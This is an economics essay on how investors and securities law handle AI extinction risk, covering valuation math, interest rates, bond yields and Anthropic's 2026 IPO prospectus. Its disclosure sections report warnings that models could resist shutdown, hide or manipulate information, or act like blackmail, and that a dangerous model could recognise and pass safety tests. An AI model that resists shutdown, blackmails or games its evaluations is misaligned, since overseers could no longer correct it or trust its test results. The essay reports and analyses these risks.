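A 10% chance of extinction in ten years, spread evenly, is about 1.05% a year. Shareholders receive each year's cash only if they are still alive, which has nearly the same effect as adding 1.05 points to the discount rate. The multiple falls from 20 to 1 ÷ (11.05% − 5%), or about 16.5, so the company is worth 17% less.

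A given risk of extinction lowers the value of a brewery and an AI lab by the same percentage if they are growing equally fast. Faster-growing companies lose more because more of their value lies in the distant future.

| Growth rate | Multiple with no extinction risk | Multiple with the risk | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5 | 11.0 | 12% |
| 5% | 20.0 | 16.5 | 17% |
| 7% | 33.3 | 24.7 | 26% |

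Someone who believed the 10% estimate would have a reason to prefer companies that pay out soon over AI labs, which mostly promise profits later. This is a small exception to the claim that the risk of extinction gives investors no reason to favor one investment over another. But the preference doesn't depend on which company is dangerous, since a fast-growing brewery would lose just as much as a fast-growing lab.

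The calculation also assumes the danger lasts forever. If it ended after ten years, the multiple in the main example would fall only to about 18.4.

Nobody could detect a discount of this size from a share price. An investor who believes in the 10% chance, but also expects AI to raise the company's growth from 5% to 6.05%, will pay 20 times next year's cash, the same as an investor who believes neither. A high share price for an AI company is therefore poor evidence that investors dismiss the danger.

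### What interest rates can reveal

If extinction risk mainly affects the choice between spending and saving, the place to look for it is the interest rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if people expect AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich. People who may not be alive in twenty years have less reason to save. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years would rather borrow and spend some of that wealth now. In both cases borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings. The simplest version of the theory is

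r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer money now to money later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1, so growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. ρ includes the chance of extinction, so a 10% chance over ten years would raise the rate from 2% to about 3%.

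Some evidence suggests that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both studies concern people's expectations about their own deaths rather than human extinction, and neither measured an interest rate.

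Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and expected growth using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and forecasts by professional economists for 89 countries. When expected growth was one percentage point higher, real rates were typically about half a point higher. But growth forecasts explained only 1% to 27% of the variation in rates, depending on the test. Many other things affect interest rates, including ageing populations and the risk that a government won't repay.

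An earlier essay, *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. It concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the world in that time or investors were badly wrong. Low rates are much better evidence about growth than about extinction. If investors had confidently expected growth of 30% a year, rates would have been very high. Hubinger's 10% would add only about one percentage point, and nobody knows what rates would be without AI precisely enough to detect that difference.

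The link with growth also has exceptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth isn't a single thing. Chow and colleagues concede that if AI kept inventing new goods worth buying, people might value an extra dollar in the future as much as they do today, and would have no reason to save less. Fear of extinction would still raise rates. Uncertainty pushes rates down, because people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or poor may save more to be safe. In the model in Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the households that are richest when AI arrives control the most automated labour, so households compete for wealth beforehand, which pushes rates up substantially.

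### What happened when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether news about AI moves interest rates. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they examined the yields on American government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading labs released major models. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas Chow and colleagues' theory suggests that they should rise on news of faster AI progress. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their predicted date for general AI.

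In a simple model, the average release means that investors lowered either their forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025), the first version of the study, calls the extreme outcomes "doom" and "bliss", where bliss is an abundance so great that nobody needs money. Savings are useless in both cases, so bond prices can't show which one investors have in mind.

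Investors seem unlikely to have been growing less worried about doom. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculates from the first version that the releases of 2023 and 2024 would together have cut investors' estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 3 percentage points. Investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 3% a year, or 26% over ten years, and then drop much or all of it while AI was improving.

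Andrews and Farboodi also found direct evidence against this explanation. If only the chance of extinction had changed, an ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one that pay on the same date should have risen by the same percentage, like the two shares that paid $200 and $100. But among longer-term bonds, the ordinary ones gained more, so investors may also have changed their minds about inflation. Other economists suggest that AI moves wealth to people who save more of it, or makes the American government more likely to repay its debts.

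Björkegren's own results cast doubt on whether AI progress lowers yields. He studied 47 models, 23 of them open, meaning that anyone can download them. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around the release of open ones, so the average effect was close to zero. The evidence for a fall around closed models is also fragile, because Andrews and Farboodi's overall result, after a correction for the number of bonds examined, is statistically significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release but not over 30.

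PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* nevertheless takes the falling yields as a sign that AI may lower real rates for some years. PIMCO manages bonds, which gain value when rates fall, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

### Why nobody profits from being right

Prices usually become more accurate because people who spot a mistake can make money from it. Chow and colleagues suggested that anyone who thought investors were underestimating AI could borrow while rates were low or bet that rates would rise. But the bet pays only if other investors change their minds while everyone is still alive. Suppose Ruth makes this bet in 2027 and AI kills everybody, without warning, in 2032. Rates never rise, so she earns nothing even though she was right.

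An investor who expects extinction does better to borrow and spend, since she at least enjoys the money. But lenders limit how much she can borrow, and if the chance of extinction is 10%, there is a 90% chance that she will have to repay the loan. So investors who underestimate the risk of extinction lose nothing to those who estimate it correctly, unless frightening evidence arrives first, and a sudden catastrophe may provide none. Markets could therefore forecast a company's profits very well and still forecast extinction poorly.

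### Catastrophes that investors survive

Most disasters leave somebody alive to collect, and then it matters a great deal which assets they own. Suppose a share in an AI lab and a government bond both cost $100 today and will be worth the following in ten years. (The figures are invented.)

| | No disaster | Survivable catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in an AI lab | $250 | $0 | $0 |
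| Government bond | $140 | $140 | $0 |

With a 10% chance of extinction, the share is worth $225 on average and the bond $126, so the share remains the better buy by the same ratio as before. If the 10% is instead the chance of a catastrophe that investors survive, the share still averages $225, but the bond is worth $140 for certain.

The bond is even more attractive to somebody who would be poor after the catastrophe. Economists often assume that people who lose two-thirds of their income value an extra dollar nine times as much as before. Multiplying the bond's payment in the catastrophe by nine makes the bond worth $252, so it is the better choice. An investor who ignores this kind of risk because "nothing pays if we all die" is mistaken by her own standards.

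Fear of a survivable disaster makes people want safe savings, which lowers the rate on safe bonds. Fear of extinction raises that rate because it makes saving seem pointless. The fall in yields around the release of new models might reflect a growing fear of disasters that investors expect to survive, though Andrews and Farboodi's data can't establish this. If both fears grew together, their effects could cancel out.

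Investors distinguished safer shares from riskier ones during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Chow and colleagues cite a study which found that American companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba lost more of their value. Another study they cite concludes that investors thought nuclear war very unlikely. Both findings make sense if investors were thinking about a war that some companies would survive.

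Mark Malek's comparison with CrowdStrike belongs at the mild end of this range. The faulty update hurt one company's shares, while the rest of the market kept working and shareholders could still find buyers. The comparison is a reasonable guide to an AI company shipping a bad product, because a diversified investor would be protected from that kind of loss. Diversification would not protect her from a cyberattack that disables banks and power stations, so the comparison is a poor guide to such an event.

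Malek compares operational failures with human extinction but leaves out the catastrophes in between. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be far worse than CrowdStrike's update, and most investors would survive it. They could prepare by holding less in the companies most likely to suffer, or by buying options that pay if the market collapses. These precautions become less reliable as the disaster gets worse, since the bank that sold the options may fail too. If an investor thinks AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction and a 10% chance of causing a lesser catastrophe, the argument that the risk can't be hedged applies only to the 2%.

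### Whether danger is good for AI shares

Mandeep Singh suggests that danger helps AI companies because customers must buy AI to defend themselves. This can be true of share prices. In the valuation example, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years lowered the multiple from 20 to 16.5. If fear also raised the company's profits by more than about 21%, its shares would be worth more than if there were no danger.

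The claim, which Axios limited to the short term, is most plausible for cyberattacks. If criminals use AI to find weaknesses in software, companies may well need AI to find them first. But they might buy that protection from a security firm instead of a frontier lab, or use a free model. Governments might also respond by restricting the technology instead of buying it. Chow and colleagues add that a government might take over a company that built AI powerful enough to transform the economy.

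An investor who owns shares across the whole market gains much less. If other companies spend an extra $10 billion on defence and the lab keeps $3 billion of it as profit, she gains through her shares in the lab but loses more through her shares in its customers. She recovers some of the difference through her shares in suppliers such as chipmakers, but the spending only protects what the customers already had. If the danger is that AI systems escape human control, buying more of these systems could also increase that danger.

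Share prices provide little support for the idea that alarming progress is good for business. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in Nvidia's shares or the American stock market around the release of new models, even when forecasters thought AI was advancing faster. This is a weak test, since investors may welcome or fear a new model for many reasons and may have expected it.

### What preventing extinction would be worth

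Economists can ask what safety is worth without using share prices. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American government agencies value a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At the same rate, one person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying. That is more than America's annual GDP per person, about $85,000, so many people couldn't pay it.

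Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many AI experts put the chance of extinction above 0.3%.

In his model, a typical person divides her income between ordinary consumption and reducing a risk that strikes once, after ten years. She should keep paying for safety until

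u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the enjoyment she gives up with her last dollar. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much that dollar reduces the chance of extinction, V is the value of the rest of her life, and β reduces that value because it lies in the future. Jones's main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction if nobody spends anything. Half of that risk can't be removed at any price, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. She cares only about people already alive.

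With these assumptions, Jones found that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then ran the model 10 million times with other assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. If the risk is 0.1%, close to the 0.12% that the median sceptical forecaster gave in 2023, the best amount in the main case is also zero.

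The 15.8% figure fails a simple cost-benefit check. If a year's consumption is $56,000, as Jones assumes, spending 15.8% of it each year would cost each person about $88,000 over the decade. That would reduce their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to measure income in ten-year blocks when calculating the effect of spending, but in single years when calculating the value of a life. If income is measured in single years throughout, the first dollar each person spends buys only about 60 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend in the main case is zero.

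Large spending can still be worthwhile if the risk is higher. At a 5% risk, the median estimate in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the first dollar buys about $3 worth of safety. Spending breaks even at a risk of about 1.6%, and concern for future generations would lower that threshold. In slides from August 2025, Jones stressed a smaller sum, saying it was easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion.

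In July 2025 the economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, praised the paper's boldness but questioned most of its inputs. He argued that Covid's deaths and costs were clear, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and nobody knows quite what spending to reduce it would achieve. He also thought the survey's wording might have influenced the experts' estimates. Most proposals for making AI safer would also change how fast it develops, so spending on safety can't be considered separately from AI's progress. And human extinction may be worse than the sum of everyone's deaths, in which case $10 million per person is too low a value.

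People may also accept different risks even if they agree on the odds. Jones's slides describe his earlier model, in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone at the start. Someone whose enjoyment of money fades slowly as she gets richer would accept a 33% chance of extinction. Someone whose enjoyment fades faster would accept 2% or less, but about 25% if AI also halved the death rate from other causes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that tolerance for extinction risk depends heavily on how fast this enjoyment is assumed to fade. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than other people. If they are, founders could judge the danger correctly and still choose a gamble that most of the public would refuse.

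Someone who would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death can't buy that much protection from AI on her own. Suppose the risk is 5% and Jones's other assumptions hold. If she alone spent $100,000 on prevention, she would lower the chance of extinction by about one in 11 billion. That reduction is worth less than a tenth of a cent to her, but about $310,000 to the 340 million Americans together, because it protects all of them.

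People who agree that protection against catastrophic AI risk is worth buying would still rather have others pay for it. Jones concludes that the labs' decisions impose huge costs on other people, and asks whether the government should tax the chips used for AI and spend the money on safety research. A tax would at least make those who want the protection help pay for it.

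## What AI companies tell the people who fund them

Investors also hear about the danger from the AI companies that want their money. In October 2026 Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and about three weeks later they paid more per share than the company had planned to charge. Companies write such warnings in large part because of American securities law, which affects what investors can learn from them.

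### What the law asks for

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public first files a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part of the form is the prospectus. SEC staff read drafts and ask for changes, but they judge only whether the company has told buyers enough. If the company describes its product and plans accurately, they can't block the sale on the grounds that the product is dangerous or the plans are reckless.

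A company has to disclose material facts, which the Supreme Court defined in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) as those a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to think important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks, the Court added that when an event may never happen, courts should consider both its probability and the size of its effect on the company. A company therefore can't leave out a disaster merely because it is unlikely. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 1% chance of bankruptcy is an expected loss of $15 billion, more than three times Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

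Only the effect on shareholders counts, and they can lose only what they paid. An accident that does $5 trillion of damage and one that does $50 trillion would both bankrupt Anthropic, so they matter equally to someone buying its shares. Limited liability weakens the threat of a lawsuit in the same way.

In the risk factors they disclose to investors, AI companies describe harm to humanity as harm to the business. In an early example, Microsoft wrote in its 2018 annual report that if its AI became controversial because of its effect on human rights or employment, "we may experience brand or reputational harm". Anthropic warned in 2026 that its brand, business and financial results could suffer if it fails to manage the safety risks of AI, according to NDTV Profit.

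Warnings also protect the company. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus contained a material falsehood or omission, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. They can recover at most the price of the offering, which in Anthropic's case was $81.3 billion. An investor who was warned of a risk can hardly claim that the company hid it. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies extra protection for forecasts that come with suitable warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings. Companies going public rely on an older doctrine under which judges read a forecast together with the cautions printed beside it, so they have more reason than most to make their warnings thorough.

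Adding a warning costs almost nothing. Suppose a lawyer thinks of an event with a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to a $10 billion lawsuit (the figures are invented). If a paragraph about the event would defeat the suit, it is worth $1 million on average and takes an hour to write. Lawyers who reason like this will include nearly everything they can think of, so a warning is weak evidence that the company believes it.

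A company may be legally liable for misleading investors if it warns that something could happen when it already has. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, on these grounds. Alphabet had discovered a flaw that exposed users' data, but afterward it still referred shareholders to its general warnings about security problems. Facebook lost a similar appeal in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the question.

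### Two early pitches

AI companies that have not gone public can describe their risks to investors more freely than public companies can, though they are still not allowed to lie. OpenAI told investors in the for-profit company it set up in 2019 that they might lose everything and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". It added that it would be hard to know what role money would play in a world with artificial general intelligence.

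This statement mostly concerns success, though people often quote it as a warning about danger. OpenAI was describing what Andrews and Farboodi call "bliss", which an investor can read about without worrying that anyone will get hurt.

OpenAI also capped its first investors' profits at 100 times their money and put its mission ahead of their returns. Such a cap would affect few venture investments, since only about 4% of the financings that Correlation Ventures studied returned even ten times the money. Microsoft invested $1 billion within months of the capped-profit company's creation. OpenAI abandoned the caps when it reorganised in October 2025.

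Anthropic's 2023 fundraising deck, which TechCrunch obtained and described that April, was closer to an ordinary sales pitch. The company wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. It also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

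An investor who believed this had a reason to pay a high price early, since there would be no second chance. But a worried reader could think the same sentence describes a race with a permanent winner, the kind that gives labs the most reason to skimp on safety. The deck shows that a company can turn a warning about AI's power into an argument for buying its shares with little change. It doesn't show what Anthropic told the same investors about the risks in conversation or in other documents.

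### Annual reports and the SpaceX prospectus

Listed companies have to update the risk factors they disclose every year. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 American companies filed across five years. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies wrote most often about legal and competitive risks. They wrote increasingly about wider harms such as cyberattacks and fraud, but many passages were generic or left out what the company was doing about the problem.

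The Conference Board, a business research group, found in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing at least one material AI risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. The most common disclosed risk was damage to reputation, at 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%.

Most of the companies in both samples use AI rather than build it, so we shouldn't expect them to discuss human extinction. Companies did adopt AI quickly in those years, but a jump from 12% to 72% in two years also suggests that lawyers added warnings because they saw them in other companies' filings. If so, investors learn little about a company from the fact that its filing includes one.

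A better comparison with Anthropic is SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June 2026. It gave risks about 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus, or 14%, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic gave them about twice that share, even though SpaceX also had rocket risks to cover. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10% or 20%, so the difference in length doesn't match the difference in the two chief executives' stated beliefs. The timing may explain some of it, since SpaceX sold its shares before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Page counts also don't measure how frank the disclosures are.

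### Anthropic's draft and its public filing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus. It revised the draft five times before filing publicly on 26 October, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Reuters saw one version in late September, so early reports of the prospectus describe an unfinished draft.

In that draft, risk factors took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body, or 31%, while Anthropic's description of its business took up 48. In the public filing, risk factors took up 93 of 335 pages, or 28%. These shares aren't strictly comparable, because people count the pages differently. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, counts 318 pages in the public version. Chakravorti's *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) reports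 that the 69,800 words on risk, nearly five hours of reading, are part of a total of about 240,000.

The best-known phrase, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", appears in both versions. Elsewhere in the public filing, Anthropic said the danger arises if people don't develop and deploy such systems responsibly. It also said that it works to reduce the risk but can't promise to succeed, and that people inside and outside the company had raised the concern, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

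Reuters found few if any earlier companies that had suggested their product could lead to human extinction. But the phrase "could pose" in Anthropic's S-1 would be equally true if the chance were one in a million or one in four. Amodei put the chance at 25%, and Hubinger put it above 10%. An investor who had followed the staff's public statements already knew more about their views than she could learn from the filing's wording. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company.

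Anthropic was more specific about how its models might misbehave. It warned that they could resist shutdown, hide or manipulate information, and behave in ways "resembling blackmail". According to IBTimes UK, the company presented this as a concern about more advanced, more independent systems and did not claim that its current models act this way. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* notes that Claude 4 had attempted blackmail in 2025. This resembles the problem in the Alphabet case, where something that had already happened was presented as a mere possibility. Anthropic has a decent answer, because the blackmail happened in an artificial test that it published itself. It also disclosed an incident that happened outside a test, in September 2025, when hackers backed by the Chinese state used its coding tool against roughly 30 targets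 and got into a few.

In the September draft, Anthropic wrote that its models may be aware of being evaluated, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This may be the most informative warning, though it got less attention than others. An example with invented figures shows why it matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that safe models always pass the safety test while dangerous ones pass it 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1%. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and then always behaves well. It will pass 55% of the time, so a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 6%. Investors who believe Anthropic's warning should therefore find a lab's test results much less reassuring.

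Anthropic also warned in the public filing that it might discover a model's abilities only after release. Even here, part of the loss it described was its own, because it might then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

The filing's section on self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, describes the danger that worries Hubinger most. According to CBS News, Anthropic warned that one model could pass its flaws to the next in ways that are hard to detect, and that new models might arrive too fast for the company to test them properly. But thezvi thinks the filing makes self-improvement the core of the business plan, since Anthropic also claimed that without self-improvement it would lose to its rivals. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton business school, told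 CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

Thezvi also notes that Anthropic told investors it would not slow down alone, except that it would let in outside evaluators. In the draft, it had called a continuous flow of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier". On 30 November, less than two weeks after people had bought shares relying on that description, Amodei announced a 14-day wait and a six-week delay to one training run. By Lifland's estimates, these measures delayed the company very little, which may be why it didn't need to tell anyone about them beforehand.

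### What Anthropic left out

In the draft, Anthropic described safety work as expensive and its returns as unclear, but didn't say how much it spends on it. It had said separately that about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research went to safety during a sample week in July, but one week is a small sample and computing power isn't the same as money. In an amendment of 2 November, Anthropic put its total contractual obligations at $895.4 billion. Investors could therefore learn what the company had promised to pay its suppliers, but had little basis for judging whether its safety spending was anywhere near the amounts in Jones's model.

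Chakravorti, a business school dean, criticizes the prospectus more broadly for presenting every harm as a possible cost to Anthropic and not counting the harm to everyone else. He and Oxfam keep a register of 103 harms and risks from AI, which includes people whom a Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a doctor whose skills faded through reliance on software. In the prospectus, Anthropic mentions overreliance once and doesn't mention the loss of skills.

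Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for people who hold no shares. The company already has a duty that could support one. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of others, and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how they have done so. Chakravorti thinks these reports describe effort rather than results. A Public Risk Statement would fill the gap left by the materiality test, because it would include losses larger than the company, but it wouldn't give its readers any way to refuse the risk.

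### Why Anthropic would publish such a warning

People have explained the warnings as candour, legal self-protection and advertising for how powerful the technology is. A single sentence can serve all three purposes, so it is more useful to ask how the prospectus would differ depending on which one mattered most.

If the company mentioned extinction in its prospectus mainly out of candour, we would expect the document to match what its leaders believe. The subject matter does match, since Amodei and his colleagues had discussed extinction for years before there were shares to sell. But a company that only wanted to be frank would probably have given some indication of the odds, or at least of how widely its own experts disagree about them, and it would have said what it spends on safety.

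Self-protection explains the document's length, its repetition, its use of "could" and "may", and why every danger in it ends in a cost to the company. The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic had little to lose by talking about existential risk for years, because the subject set its brand apart, but that the company can be sued over a prospectus. Legal liability makes a company less likely to lie in a prospectus, but it also gives the company a reason to include warnings it doesn't much believe. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks.

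Some people suspected that the warnings were marketing before the prospectus came out. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, broadcast in November 2025, Amodei was accused of exaggerating the risks to help his business. He replied that people can already verify some of what he says and that the rest depends on the future. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, thought the labs' calls for caution in September 2026 were meant to win over investors and could keep smaller rivals out, by making the largest labs look like the safest choice.

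The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus seem to be more than advertising, though parts of the document do read like an advertisement. Anthropic wrote that the market "will reward" trustworthy AI systems, and a second report in Hindustan Times found that it presented itself as the company best placed to deal with the danger. But Anthropic sells safety, so it would be unlikely to admit in an advertisement that its safety tests may not work. A company trying to win admiration by frightening people would probably also say more about extinction, which thezvi found the prospectus mentions only briefly. The warnings have been politically damaging too. President Trump called the labs' fears a "hoax", and Anthropic needs the government as a customer and a regulator.

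Most likely, Anthropic listed extinction as a risk because it sincerely believes it is one, its lawyers decided how to describe it, and the salesmanship is mostly in the pages about the business. Several pieces of evidence could overturn this explanation. Comparing successive drafts would show whether the company strengthened or softened its warnings, and National Law Review makes such comparisons to infer which changes SEC staff may have asked for. The SEC also normally publishes its letters to a company some weeks after an offering. If those letters show that the staff had to request the passage on existential risk, candour would be a less likely reason for its inclusion.

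OpenAI's prospectus would be another test, but the company put off its listing after filing a confidential draft in June. If the prospectus eventually warns of extinction in much the same words as Anthropic's, lawyers are probably following that precedent. The strongest evidence would be private documents in which executives estimate the danger for themselves, and these usually become public only through lawsuits.

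### Suing over silence and over speech

Eight American states have sued OpenAI, alleging that it concealed risks. The allegation doesn't establish what OpenAI knew, but if the case goes ahead, the states' lawyers can demand internal documents and compare them with the company's public statements.

Anthropic faces nearly the opposite complaint. A coalition of advocacy groups has sued it and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Disclosing a danger lowers a company's risk of the first kind of suit but supplies evidence for the second, because the company can't easily claim later that nobody foresaw the harm. Anthropic listed this as a risk factor, warning that its statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation".

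So a warning protects a company against shareholder lawsuits but makes it more vulnerable to claims from victims. Shareholders are more likely to sue in an ordinary year, though victims' claims after a catastrophe would be far larger. If the eight states win, staying silent will become more expensive, and other labs will issue more warnings regardless of what they believe. Investors would then learn less from each warning.

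### What the share sale can and can't show

Anthropic sold 980 million shares on 18 November, up from the 825 million it first planned. Orders came to nearly seven times the shares on offer, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO*, though some reports said six. The table shows what happened to the price. The last column is scaled from the company's $1.5 trillion valuation at the sale.

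| | Price per share | Value of the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Planned range | $70 to $78 | $1.3 to $1.4 trillion |
| Sale price, 18 November | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.8 trillion |

People who got shares in Anthropic's IPO gained 17% in a day, while those who bought at the first trade lost 13%. Before the opening bell, Amodei spoke of AI's "very real risks". *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (Katz, 2026) refers to a different fear, that AI is a bubble, which was also the most common answer in Bank of America's November survey of fund managers.

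The sale shows that a company can raise money after telling investors in writing that its technology might end humanity. It doesn't show how much the warnings reduced demand, because Anthropic didn't hold a second sale without them. Underwriters also choose a price at which they expect more orders than shares, so any fear among investors would lower the price, and orders would still be high. In the valuation example, a 10% chance of extinction over ten years cut a company's value by 17%. If Anthropic's buyers had applied that discount to shares otherwise worth about $100, the sale at $83 could still have attracted seven times as many orders as it needed.

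The warnings were not new either. Amodei had been giving interviews about the danger since 2023, and Reuters had described the draft seven weeks before the sale. The target for Anthropic's valuation did fall before the sale, from about $2 trillion in early October to $1.5 trillion. The warnings in the prospectus may have contributed, but enthusiasm for AI shares had also cooled because of worries about heavy spending and weaker demand.

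The order book exaggerates demand too. Investors who expect to get a seventh of what they ask for have a reason to ask for more than they want. Some also meant to sell quickly, since unofficial trading before the sale already suggested a price close to $100. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about one chance in 35,000 a day, so it hardly matters to somebody who plans to sell the same day. A longer-term buyer might reason as thezvi does, that Anthropic's shares and bonds perform identically if AI kills everyone. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft, which agreed to buy $26 billion of shares privately at the sale price, had other reasons to invest because they all sell chips or computing power.

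### Whether risk factors move prices

Campbell, Chen and colleagues found in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014) that American companies facing more risk wrote more about it in their risk disclosures, and that investors took them into account when judging how risky a company was. This counts against the common view that such disclosures are pure boilerplate.

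In *IPO first-day returns, offer price revisions, volatility, and form S-1 language*, Loughran and McDonald (2013) studied nearly 1,900 offerings between 1997 and 2010. Companies that used more uncertain language in their filings tended to have larger price revisions before the sale and larger rises on the first day. One explanation is that buyers demand a lower price when they can't tell what a company is worth. If so, a vague, worrying prospectus reduces the amount a company raises, even if its shares rise sharply on the first day. Anthropic would have raised almost $14 billion more if it had sold its shares at the first day's closing price. But its 17% rise was slightly below the average of about 19% that Ritter records for American offerings since 1980, so it isn't evidence that the warnings had an unusual effect.

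Investors can also overlook information that companies publish. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared companies' reports with the previous year's versions. Prices hardly moved when a company changed its wording, but over the following months the companies that had made large changes did worse than those that had made few. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Prices eventually corrected because the trouble arrived and showed up in the companies' results, which would not happen with extinction.

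None of these studies concerned a risk to people outside the company. They also compared many firms, whereas only Anthropic is known for a warning like this. The market's reaction to Amodei's essay of 12 September is weaker evidence but more relevant. Over the next two trading days, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in value. According to Hindustan Times, traders worried that labs working more slowly would buy fewer chips. Prices rose again once Amodei and Altman made clear they did not plan to cut investment, and excitement about a new assistant from Meta also helped. Amodei had not withdrawn his prediction that a swarm of AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet.

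## Persuading founders and private investors

Investors in a private lab can negotiate terms before they fund it, whereas buyers of listed shares have to take the company as it is. People who worry about catastrophic AI risk therefore have a reason to raise it with private investors before they sign. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became an investor himself and backed both DeepMind and Anthropic. He explained in *I invest in AI. It's the biggest risk to humanity* (2023) that he did so to have "a voice of concern from the inside".

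Adekoya (2025) reviewed four large American venture firms and argues that such firms steer the industry through the projects they fund and the boards they join. Adekoya suggests tying their investments to safety milestones or independent oversight. But a 2024 research proposal, *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, calls investors' role in the race to build advanced AI "unclear".

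The case for lobbying private funders needs four premises:

1. Funders influence what a lab does.
2. They would use that influence if somebody persuaded them of the danger.
3. Other investors would not simply replace the money they withhold.
4. What they demand would lower the risk.

An investor who argues for caution from inside a company can manage without scarce money, but one who threatens to walk away can't.

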